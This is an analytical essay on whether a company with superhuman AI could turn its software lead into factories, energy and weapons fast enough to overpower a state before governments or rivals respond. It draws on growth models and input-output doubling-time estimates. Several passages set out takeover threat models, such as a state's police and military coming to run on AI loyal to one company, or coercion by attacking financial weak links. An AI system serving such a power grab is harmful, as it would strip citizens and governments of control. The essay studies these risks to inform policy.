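# Converting a lead in AI software into industrial and economic power

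## What a company with superhuman software has, and what it lacks

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) control their models and the large data centres that run them, but own few factories, mines or power stations. Many people in the field expect AI to overtake human experts at most intellectual work, and some expect this within a few years. This raises the worry that the first company to get there might become more powerful than the state that governs it. Software cannot dig ore or assemble drones without machines, so whether the company could gain that much power depends largely on what else it would need, and on whether governments and rivals would have time to react while it acquired those things.

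*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the "powerful AI" that such a company would have. It is a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can run as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can do whatever a person can do through a screen and a keyboard, such as writing software, ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. A million copies at ten times human speed would do the thinking of ten million people. By comparison, *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project at 130,000 people and Amazon's at 1.5 million. But the copies have no bodies, so the company would still lack workers for physical jobs such as pouring concrete.

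*Cognitive labour* is thinking and communicating that a worker can do entirely on a computer. *Physical capital* is the stock of machines, buildings, vehicles and infrastructure used in production. *Conversion* means turning an advantage in cognitive labour into control of physical production. The *conversion delay* is the time from gaining a lead in AI software to controlling enough physical production to overpower a given state. The *lead time* is how long the company stays clearly ahead of its nearest rival in AI capability. The *response time* is how long a government or rival takes to notice the leader's growth and act effectively against it.

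### The software in late 2026

No company had the kind of software Amodei describes in November 2026, though the systems were improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by the testing organisation METR on 20 November, say these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models that month, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) collects the vendors' own scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, but 51.4% on AutomationBench, where Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9%. No independent tester has confirmed these scores.

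Outside reviewers found the same unevenness. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ran the new models on 206 tasks from eleven fields. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came top, but they judged it bad at software engineering. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, found that it solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. None of these systems does all cognitive labour. Damon Binder (2026), who had tried and failed to automate his own job, wrote in August in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that current systems were "not close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which he takes to mean AI that does the work humans can do at a competitive cost). In robotics, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's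 Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz lines with 96% success, but this is a narrow task in a factory that another company owns.

Leads were also short. Ajeya Cotra writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another on the relevant trends for the past couple of years. According to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 led one widely used index in November only at its maximum setting; at the next setting down, the leading models tied. Cotra does not expect this closeness to last if a *software intelligence explosion* begins, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing improvement of AI through AI research, without more hardware. Because research would move so much faster, a lead of the same few months would mean a far larger gap in capability.

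### Rich, bigger than the state, bigger than the world

In arguments about AI companies and power, people often conflate three thresholds: being very rich, outproducing the host state, and outproducing the rest of the world.

Amodei's economic worry is that great wealth could let a small group steer government policy. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP). The same share today would be $600 billion, and Elon Musk, at roughly $700 billion, has already passed it. Amodei can imagine AI companies, chip companies and perhaps the firms that build on them taking about $3 trillion a year in revenue. His figures imply a US GDP of about $30 trillion, so this revenue would equal about a tenth of the economy. It would be split among many firms, and revenue overstates what a firm itself produces. The government could still tax, regulate or seize what the group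 owns. Amodei writes that AI companies mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state".

A company outproduces its host state when it makes more each year than the rest of the country's economy. This threshold is very high for an American company, because the United States accounts for about a quarter of world output, while 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1%. It would be much lower for a company based in a small country. None of the main authors uses this exact threshold. Binder compares the industrial bases of whole states. Cotra comes closest, since she asks when a company could threaten the US military, but in her scenarios the company does so through weapons or the government's dependence on its AI, and doesn't need to outproduce the country.

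*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, sets the threshold for outproducing the world at more than half of world GDP. A company would reach it by acquiring more than half of the world's physical capital. The threshold is half because other economies can trade with one another. If growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, a leader with 25% of world output still loses to the other 75% when they trade, because together they are the bigger economy. Above half, no coalition of the others is larger. 80,000 Hours means the same threshold by "outgrowing the world".

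A broader concept is the *decisive strategic advantage*, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Someone has one when their lead in technology and other respects is large enough to let them dominate the world completely. The definition isn't limited to economic output, so a weapon could confer such an advantage as well as an economy. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that the notion is relative, since technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be a much higher bar than being able to threaten destruction. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises Bostrom's view that whether a project gains this advantage depends on its lead over the next project, which depends on how fast AI improves, how ideas spread and whether somebody seizes the gains.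 Grace points out that very capable AI need not give anyone this position. If a company sells copies to thousands of customers with different aims, the AI may do most of the world's work without any single party controlling it.

Grace also printed a reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump unlikely. His reasoning still holds, but the figure is out of date because a larger budget requires a smaller gain, and a company that spends $100 billion would need a hundredfold one. One reader objected that nobody needs half of the world economy to dominate it, since controlling the armies of the northern hemisphere would be enough. Christiano answered that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets seized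 by force than to start seizing other people's.

That exchange depends on how production becomes military force. Binder recalls that American war planners once funded detailed accounts of industry to learn how fast it could switch to making arms. An automated economy, he argues, would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones, and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. If its output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. Two cautions apply when a company challenges a state. States start with arsenals built up over decades, some of them nuclear, so matching a state's yearly output is not the same as matching its strength. And a company whose output is mostly office software has no weapons, since only production that can make weapons or the machines for making them counts.

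### What the company would have to acquire

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that once AGI exists in data centres, the main limit on its influence becomes physical embodiment and infrastructure. He expects a rapid economic transformation to overcome that limit. These missing inputs may be what economists call *bottlenecks*, inputs so hard to replace that their scarcity limits output however plentiful the other inputs are. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input replaces another, and when it is below 1, the scarcer input sets the limit.

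| Missing input | Bought, built, or in one supplier's hands? |
| --- | --- |
| Machines that can act | Small numbers can be bought; large numbers must be built |
| Factories | Existing ones can be bought or rented; extra capacity must be built |
| Energy | Can be bought where there is spare supply; beyond that, power plants must be built |
| Materials | Mostly bought on open markets; large increases need new mines and refineries |
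| Advanced chips | Bought from a few makers, who all depend on one supplier of a key machine |
| Land | Can be bought or leased |
| Permission to build | Comes only from the government of the place |

According to Binder, control was long the weak point of industrial machines. Robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for half a century, but they could not see or think, and AI would fix that. He concedes that few autonomous robots exist and that the machine tools for making more are in short supply. At first, a company could fill some of the gap by hiring people and having AI tell them what to do. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) puts the time to build a new factory at one to two years, and at less than a year for some very ambitious projects.

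Binder is not very worried about materials, because mining is only about 1% of output and even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. He thinks oil is the only resource that would run short. But this argument relies on an average across the whole economy, and production could still depend on a single refined material that only one firm makes. He worries more about energy, because power generation is already a large industry and takes a lot of capital to expand.

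Chips pose a particular difficulty because the company needs them to run its AI as well as to build things. A *fab* is a factory that makes semiconductor chips on silicon wafers, and a *foundry*, such as Taiwan's TSMC, is a company that makes chips designed by others. *Yield* is the share of chips on a wafer that work. The finest patterns require *EUV lithography*, printing with extreme-ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. Amodei, arguing for export controls on China, calls chips and the tools for making them the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. A company whose suppliers cut it off would face the same obstacle. Forethought judges that even the United States could not make semiconductors alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* concludes more generally that the less a leading project's intelligence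 explosion relies on third parties, the more powerful the project is relative to everyone else.

Permission also has only one source, the state that the company would be trying to overpower. Amodei says that much of what a company would need to build the tools of an AI autocracy would be illegal, or at least "exceedingly suspicious".

### The delay argument

Put together, these shortages yield an argument that a lead in software would not be enough to overpower a state. It has four premises:

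1. Conversion takes time.
2. Governments or rivals notice while conversion is still under way.
3. They can act effectively before it is complete.
4. The company has no faster route to power.

If all four hold, the company succeeds only if its conversion delay is shorter than both its lead time and the response time of everyone who might stop it. Forethought calls the one-company case a "race against time" that ends when a second company automates AI research and gets a similar number of chips.

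The case for the first premise is good. Forethought observes that millions of copies of a powerful model can run at once after it is trained, whereas making millions of humanoid robots would take years even with a perfected design.

Construction sites and power lines seem easy to notice, but their purpose may be harder to understand. 80,000 Hours worries that when events move too fast for people to follow unaided, officials and voters will come to rely on AI advisers whose makers have a stake in the advice.

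Forethought thinks the government would have very strong national-security reasons to step in. It also expects the company to resist by lobbying, fighting antitrust cases in court, and making the state over-reliant on its services. How long the government takes to act effectively would therefore depend partly on the company, which makes it hard to treat as a fixed number.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Cotra offers two ways around it. The first is that a company that keeps its best AI to itself might rapidly develop advanced weapons. Unless the weapons are software, somebody still has to manufacture them, so this route shortens the conversion delay but does not remove it. The second route avoids conversion. If only the leader's AI can defend against attacks by comparable AI, the police and the military will have to run on it, and the state will have supplied the drones, the bases and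 the legal authority. If that AI is loyal to the company, the company would not need to take over any factories. Amodei doubts that control requires a physical presence, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. These arguments concern systems that do not yet exist, but they limit the delay argument to a company that has to build its own strength because the state has not come to depend on its AI.

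### The claim that industry would outrun any response

The opposing view is that conversion takes time, but not long enough to matter. It relies on the idea of an *industrial explosion*, self-reinforcing growth in physical production that begins once automated factories can build more automated factories. The *doubling time* measures how fast this growth is: it is the time a quantity such as the stock of robots takes to double.

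Binder works from *input-output tables*, official accounts of what each industry buys from the others. He uses them to compute the *von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its surplus output. He calculates that a fully automated economy using American production methods would double in size about once a year, with no new technology. He doesn't expect regulation to stop this growth, because he thinks that if one US state or country banned the robots, another would allow them, and the incentive to allow them would persist.

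However, Binder writes about whole economies, and his growth rate applies to an economy that is already fully automated. Starting from today's factories, he expects total production to take several years to double for the first time, and a government would probably notice in that time. The willing government he imagines would also have authority over the companies on its soil, so his argument against bans does little to show that a company could escape state control.

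Growth this fast might not stay with one owner either. *Technological diffusion* is the spread of a technology from its first users to others, by sale, copying or theft. Forethought expects a lot of it by default. American AI firms would compete to sell their cognitive labour abroad, AI would direct workers in existing German factories to build the new robots, and Germany would then have the robots. A single company could limit diffusion more easily than a country could, because it can refuse any trade that helps others catch up. Forethought still called it plausible but unlikely that one company would outgrow the world, because it calculated that the company's physical capital would have to double every month for nine months. It later added a note raising the odds, because the company would have the AI that exists after a software intelligence explosion, which might make physical capital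 double much faster than the first AGI could.

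## What growth theory says when only thinking becomes cheap

Binder's estimate that output could double every year assumes that machines already do the physical work. A company with a lead in AI software would instead have a vast supply of cognitive labour in an economy that still had today's factories, robots and building workers. Growth theory, the part of economics that explains how fast output rises and why, offers a way to calculate what a gain in cognitive labour alone is worth.

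### Two inputs that need each other

Suppose an economy makes everything from two inputs. C is cognitive labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. P is physical input: machines, buildings, materials and manual work. Economists often combine two inputs with a formula that holds the elasticity of substitution constant:

Y = [aC^r + (1 − a)P^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of thinking in production. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 0.5 and thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical input, producers raise their use of thinking relative to physical input by only about 0.5%, so they spend a smaller share of their money on thinking.

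If a is 0.5 and C and P both start at 1, output also starts at 1. C then rises 100-fold while P stays at 1. If the elasticity is 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × P, and output rises tenfold. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 1.98. More thinking shrinks the term 0.5/100 towards zero, so output can never pass 1/0.5, or 2.

| Elasticity | r | Output after C rises 100-fold | Ceiling with unlimited C |
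| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | none |

At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling thinking (C) again, from 100 to 200, adds about half a percent to output. Doubling machines (P) instead raises output from 1.98 to 3.92.

The same arithmetic is bad for a company that sells thinking. In a competitive market, cognitive labour's share of all income falls from half to about 1% after the 100-fold increase. Its total earnings fall by 96%, and the owners of physical input receive nearly all income. A company with no close rival could avoid this by selling less and keeping the price up, but only while its lead lasts. More generally, when one part of an economy becomes far more productive, spending shifts towards the parts that do not, and they increasingly determine how fast the economy grows.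 Economists call this pattern *cost disease*, after work by William Baumol in the 1960s.

### Tasks that lag behind

Production involves many kinds of work, and AI may not take them all over at once. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019), therefore splits production into a long list of essential tasks, some of which machines can do and the rest of which only people can do. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a literature review by Trammell and Korinek (2023), works through this model, in which capital spreads evenly over the automated tasks while workers concentrate in the others.

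Output can rise further when displaced workers move into the remaining tasks. Suppose an unlimited number of machines take over half the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output can then reach four times its original level rather than twice, because the displaced workers double the labour available for the other tasks. If machines take over 90% of the tasks, output can reach a hundred times its original level. This assumes that a former accountant can do whatever work remains, which is optimistic for jobs such as welding. The calculation still shows why a company short of robots could benefit from hiring people to work under AI direction. But if automation stops while some essential tasks still need people, the growth it produces stops too.

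Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the lagging tasks "weak links" and try to measure how much they matter. They choose an elasticity between tasks of 0.3, for two reasons. First, a review of many studies puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because they also reflect firms switching tasks from people to machines. Second, an elasticity below 1 would explain why the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

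In their history of American business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers did. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. However, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement".

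They then run the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060, so in practice the model stops applying before then. Even in that case, growth explodes only when the last weak links are gone. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, since breaking one link can damage the whole chain. His example is someone using AI to hack the financial system. A company that wanted to coerce a state rather than outproduce it could exploit the same weakness without owning a factory.

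The dates deserve little trust. Jones and Tonetti mark their paper as preliminary, and Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites quite different figures from an earlier version: output 4% higher by 2040, and an explosion that might be detectable after 2100. Coey traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to weak links, but they also disagree about timing. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post on a talk by Jones, reports that Jones's fastest scenario has growth of 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, because they think automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

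### When machines can make machines

The worked example has a ceiling of 2 because P is fixed. If AI can run robots that build more robots, the economy can produce more P, and the ceiling need not hold.

Trammell and Korinek start with the extreme case, in which machines can replace workers completely. Output is then Y = AK + BL, where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, B is what a worker produces, and A is how many machines a machine can build in a year. The stock of machines grows at a yearly rate of sA − d, where s is the share of output that goes into new machines and d is the share of old machines that wear out. Suppose each machine can build one more a year, half of all output goes into new machines, and a tenth of the stock wears out each year. The stock then grows by 40% a year and doubles in about two years, with no new inventions. If A rises over time, growth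 speeds up from year to year.

With thinking plentiful and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output is roughly twice the physical input, P. If P doubles every two years, the limit on output does too. The shortage of physical input then limits how fast the economy grows, but not how large it can become. This is the best reply to the argument from complementary inputs, and it implies that the conversion delay depends mainly on how quickly P doubles and on the size of the initial stock of capable machines.

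Trammell and Korinek show that growth can be rapid even if machines replace people only in making capital goods, while consumer services still depend on scarce human labour. An economy could be short of nurses and still double its stock of robots every two years. This case may matter more than full automation in a contest for power, because the part of the economy that makes machines also makes weapons. GDP could grow modestly, because services such as haircuts and nursing would hold it back, while military potential grew much faster.

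Land and minerals are harder to multiply. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources at under 5% of income and assume that other inputs can partly replace them, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Once machines do all the work, long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the resource share. With a share of 5%, technical progress of 1% a year supports growth of 20% a year. Today labour is also scarce and capital earns about a third of income, so the divisor is about two-thirds and the same technical progress supports growth of only 1.5%. If resources are harder to replace than the model assumes, they eventually cap output.

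How hard these inputs are to replace depends on how long producers have to adjust. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of the elasticity of substitution for energy are often far below 1 over short periods and considerably higher over longer ones. A firm cannot run a furnace on less fuel this month, but it can buy a different furnace in a few years. A company trying to turn a lead of months into factories would face the low short-run elasticities, even if the long-run ones favour fast growth.

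### Research as a way round the shortage

Cheap thinking also makes research cheap, so a company might use its AI to invent better robots rather than wait for more of the existing ones. Trammell and Korinek find that the effect of automating research alone is much less certain than that of automating production. One widely used estimate for the whole US economy implies that increasing the number of researchers by 1% a year sustains technical progress of only about a third of a percent a year, because ideas get harder to find. At that rate, automating research produces a burst of progress but no lasting explosion. Estimates for specific fields are higher, with the same increase in researchers sustaining progress of about 5% a year in computer chips and more than 1% in software. Those rates could support explosive progress in both fields if nothing else held them back.

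Research often needs information that comes only from making and using things. More researchers cannot supply that information, so the lack of it may well hold them back. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) makes a related mathematical point about AI that improves AI. Growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if each trip round the feedback loop takes less and less time. If the trip time is fixed, growth can still outpace any exponential, but it cannot become infinite at a finite date. Ord writes about AI research, but the mathematics also applies to factories. If a new robot plant always takes a year to build, larger gains from each plant do not shorten the construction time.

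Economic data showed no sign of either route when Trammell and Korinek revised their review in September 2025. They draw on tests that William Nordhaus (2021) proposed for an approaching economic singularity, meaning growth that accelerates without limit. If capital were starting to replace labour fully, the growth rate and capital's share of income should rise, and information technology should make up a fast-growing share of capital. Nordhaus found that capital and labour were still complements, growth was not rising and capital's share had increased only modestly. Updating the tests to 2025 did not change the result, and the supply chains for robots and computer equipment also showed little sign of explosive growth. This is good evidence that conversion had not begun, but weak evidence about how fast it would go, because such data would give little warning of a sudden breakthrough in AI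 research.

### Physical work that resists automation

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo defines a bottleneck more exactly. A kind of work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work also does, or when an extra unit of it becomes worth an unlimited amount. In his model, AI can do any human task given enough computing power, so all bottleneck work is eventually automated and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

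Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, drops the assumption that all tasks are about equally hard to automate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that moving and handling objects, which people find easy, is often harder for machines than logic and mathematics. Bara's example has one cognitive task and one physical task, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them. Replacing an hour of human thinking takes 10^14 computer operations, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10^21. Replacing a workforce that supplies a billion hours a year therefore takes 10^23 operations a year for thinking and 10^30 for physical work. Computing power starts at 10^22 operations a year and grows by about 22% a year, so there is enough to replace the thinking after about 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92.

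The 80-year gap depends heavily on that growth rate. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the stock of computing power in Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months. At that rate, the cognitive task would be automatable in under 3 years and the physical task in about 22. The starting supply of computing power is also doubtful, because Bara's introduction gives it as 10^22 operations per second, not per year. With that supply, the cognitive task would already be automatable and the physical task would follow in about six years, even at 22% growth. The example also assumes that computing power does the physical task directly, without robots, so it leaves out the time needed to build machines, which is most of what conversion involves. Bara shows that workers keep a lasting share of income if some essential physical task can never be automated.

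*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) studies the path to full automation, assuming that AI learns each task from data that people and machines generate by doing it. With a fixed stock of capital, automation may start fast but finishes slowly, leaving a long tail of tasks that are still cheaper to give to people. When the economy can reinvest in more capital, growth still explodes in finite time. If the assumption about data is right, a software company without factories has an additional handicap, because existing manufacturers hold much of the data its robots need.

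*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines how automation is financed. Workers' savings fund part of today's investment, and automation can shrink those savings by reducing wages. "Breakaway" is the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI are enough to finance further automation. More automation can bring breakaway closer even if it lowers total output, provided it shifts enough income to the owners of machines. A company could reach a similar point alone, when its profits covered the cost of its expansion, but it would still need suppliers with machines to deliver.

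### Limits to intelligence and to its spread

Amodei made an informal version of the complementarity argument in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps with a task when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force without enough planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that can limit the returns: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Cells, for instance, divide no faster when the scientist studying them is smarter. But Amodei expects AI to get around most of these limits over time, in part by designing experiments that need fewer steps. He guesses that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up that is much smaller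 than the increase in thinking that produced it.

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, turn this intuition into a model in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector and combine the two with the constant-elasticity formula. If the sectors are complements and physical capital grows slowly, the returns to intelligence saturate however fast AI improves. The reply about self-copying machines applies here too, because capable AI might make physical capital grow faster, though this is disputed.

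In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute the delay instead to the stages after AI methods are invented, when useful products are developed and firms and institutions adopt them. Adoption is limited by how fast organisations change their routines, rules and staff, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Past technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity. This is a strong argument against a sudden transformation of the whole economy. It applies less to a company that builds new factories around its own AI, because that company has no old routines to change and no customers to persuade. It would still need permits, power connections and parts from organisations that work at the usual pace.

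### What economists forecast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* between October 2025 and February 2026, and 64 of them forecast US growth. One question asked them to assume rapid progress, with AI better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and robots able to help in any home or factory as cheaply and reliably as people.

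| US GDP growth a year, median forecast | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists, overall expectation | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Economists, assuming rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts, assuming rapid progress | 3.7% | 5.3% |

At 3.5% a year an economy doubles in 20 years, compared with Binder's one year. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven adoption, and they also cited ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Their forecasts were uncertain, with the median economist giving a range of 1% to 7% annual growth for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from differing views of how capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how fast AI would improve.

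These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the theory of self-copying machines if robots can do most factory work for what human workers cost. But the scenario described what AI could do, and respondents were told that regulation or social norms might delay its use. The economists may therefore have been forecasting a society that has such robots but builds them slowly. Their forecasts are useful evidence about ordinary markets, but weaker evidence about a determined company with a reason to build as many robots as it can.

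### From an economy to a single company

Nobody has measured the elasticity between thinking and physical input, which is the one that matters most in the worked example. The estimates behind Jones and Tonetti's figure are for capital and labour, and they come from economies in which relative prices moved gradually and people remained essential almost everywhere. A 100-fold rise in cognitive labour is far outside that experience, and producers might respond by redesigning products and factories in ways that raise the elasticity. In the table above, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.8 lifts the ceiling from 1.35 to 16.

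A second gap between the models and one company's problem is that P in the formula is the whole economy's physical input. A fixed P caps total output, but a company can still increase its own share by buying machines from others. The models also assume that any buyer can get any input at the market price, whereas a real supplier can refuse to sell or be ordered to refuse by a government.

Finally, P combines cranes, copper wire and the machines that print chips into a single quantity. A company might have far more cranes than it needs and still have to halt production because it lacks one part. The input-output tables that Binder uses separate these goods by industry, so they can be used to estimate how long a complete set of machines would take to copy itself.

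## How fast automated industry could copy itself

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to study how industries depend on one another. To build one, statisticians ask businesses what they buy and from which industries, then add up the answers. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

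The von Neumann growth rate of a system of industries is a suitable measure for an economy that can manufacture its own workers, because growth then depends on how quickly machines, buildings and power stations can produce more of themselves.

### A worked example with two industries

The condition for steady growth at the maximum rate is

x = Ax + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. A gives the inputs each industry uses up per unit of output, including replacements for worn-out equipment. B gives the stock of capital goods each industry needs per unit of yearly output, and g is the growth rate. Everything the economy makes is either used up in production (Ax) or added to the stock of capital (gBx), and nothing goes to consumers.

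Take an economy that makes only machines and energy. The numbers are invented.

| Needed per unit of yearly output | To make machines | To make energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines used up | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Energy used up | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stock of machines | 1 | 2 |

So A = [[0.2, 0.1], [0.1, 0.1]] and B = [[1, 2], [0, 0]]. The second row of B is zero because this economy doesn't store energy as capital.

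If m is machine output and e is energy output, then e = 0.1m + 0.1e, because energy output has to match energy use. This gives m = 9e, so the economy makes nine units of machines for each unit of energy. Of those nine, 1.8 go into making machines and 0.1 into making energy, which leaves 7.1 for expansion. The existing stock of machines is 9 × 1 + 1 × 2, or 11, so it can grow at 7.1/11, or about 0.645 a year. With continuous compounding, the doubling time is (ln 2)/0.645, or about 1.07 years.

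A small industry can slow the whole economy if it needs a lot of capital. Energy is only a tenth of output, but if producing it needed a stock of 10 machines per unit of output instead of 2, the total stock would be 19, growth would fall to 0.374 a year and the doubling time would rise to 1.85 years.

### The estimate for the United States

Binder applies this method to American data in a 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The government's 2017 tables cover 402 industries. Binder uses the 398 that match a product category and adds one for robots and one for the data centres that would control them. He includes roads, water systems and public power plants, which brings the capital stock to about $34 trillion. He assumes production methods stay as they were in 2017, except that robots and AI replace every worker.

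The table converts his growth rates into doubling times. Each row keeps the deductions of the rows before it.

| Doubling time in months | Today's running hours | Round the clock, with normal stoppages | Round the clock, no stoppages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| With mining and fuel costs doubled | 16 | 12 | 7 |
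| With construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| With household consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. He bases his headline result on this range, that the economy would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. The cost of replacing workers matters little. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000, and making both robots and computing ten times as expensive raises the doubling time in the second row only from 15 months to 25.

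Construction delays slow growth because an unfinished factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy grows. The table assumes an average of six months between adding materials to a building and putting the building into use, which corresponds to a construction time of about a year because builders add materials gradually. Even with an average wait of two years for buildings, the doubling time is 17 months if plants run round the clock with normal stoppages and labour costs are the only other deduction.

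Consumption has a larger effect. In his August article, Binder calculates that an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months, roughly what halving the growth rate in the middle column's second row would give. The last row is slower because it also includes costlier mining and construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly than in any of these estimates because people consume about four-fifths of output, most investment only replaces worn-out equipment, and extra factories would be useless without workers to staff them.

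The result also holds outside the United States. Binder repeats the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries and finds a typical doubling time of 1.3 years, with Germany the slowest at 1.8 years. But all of these rates apply to an economy with an unusual mix of industries. Machinery makes up 17% of its output, compared with 1.1% in the United States today, and construction makes up almost 20%, compared with under 5%.

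### Why the first doubling is slower

An actual automated sector would start from almost nothing and need investment from the existing economy. Let Y be today's yearly output, i the share of it that investors put into the automated sector, and K that sector's stock of capital. If the sector reinvests all its own output, then

dK/dt = gK + iY

and, starting from zero, K = (iY/g)(e^(gt) − 1). Let k be the capital needed per unit of yearly output. Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy, which happens when K reaches kY. The time this takes is

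t = ln(1 + gk/i)/g

About 13% of US GDP goes into buildings, equipment and housing, which Binder takes as a rough upper limit on i. At that share, he finds that the first doubling takes about five years. Because this time depends on the logarithm of i, it rises slowly as investment falls. If g is 0.6 and k is 3, for example, the first doubling takes 4.5 years with 13% of GDP invested, 8.7 years with 1% and 12.5 years with 0.1%.

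This formula treats all capital as interchangeable. Binder also models the change industry by industry, with 71 industry groups and household consumption held at today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because an economy that mostly serves consumers makes little of either. Electricity output grows much more slowly because the industry is already large and capital-heavy. It cannot double in the first two years even if the economy reinvests everything it can. With a half-year construction delay and half of output reinvested, electricity takes 4.3 years to double and 2.3 more to double again. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. Stripping offices and houses for parts saves a few months at most, since most buildings are in use and houses are little help in building factories.

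For a contest between a company and a state, this slow start matters more than the later doubling time, because it comes when the automated sector is still small and depends on goods that other people make. Binder also counts from the point when AI can already do every job, so any time spent learning to build automated factories is extra.

### Raw materials and fuel

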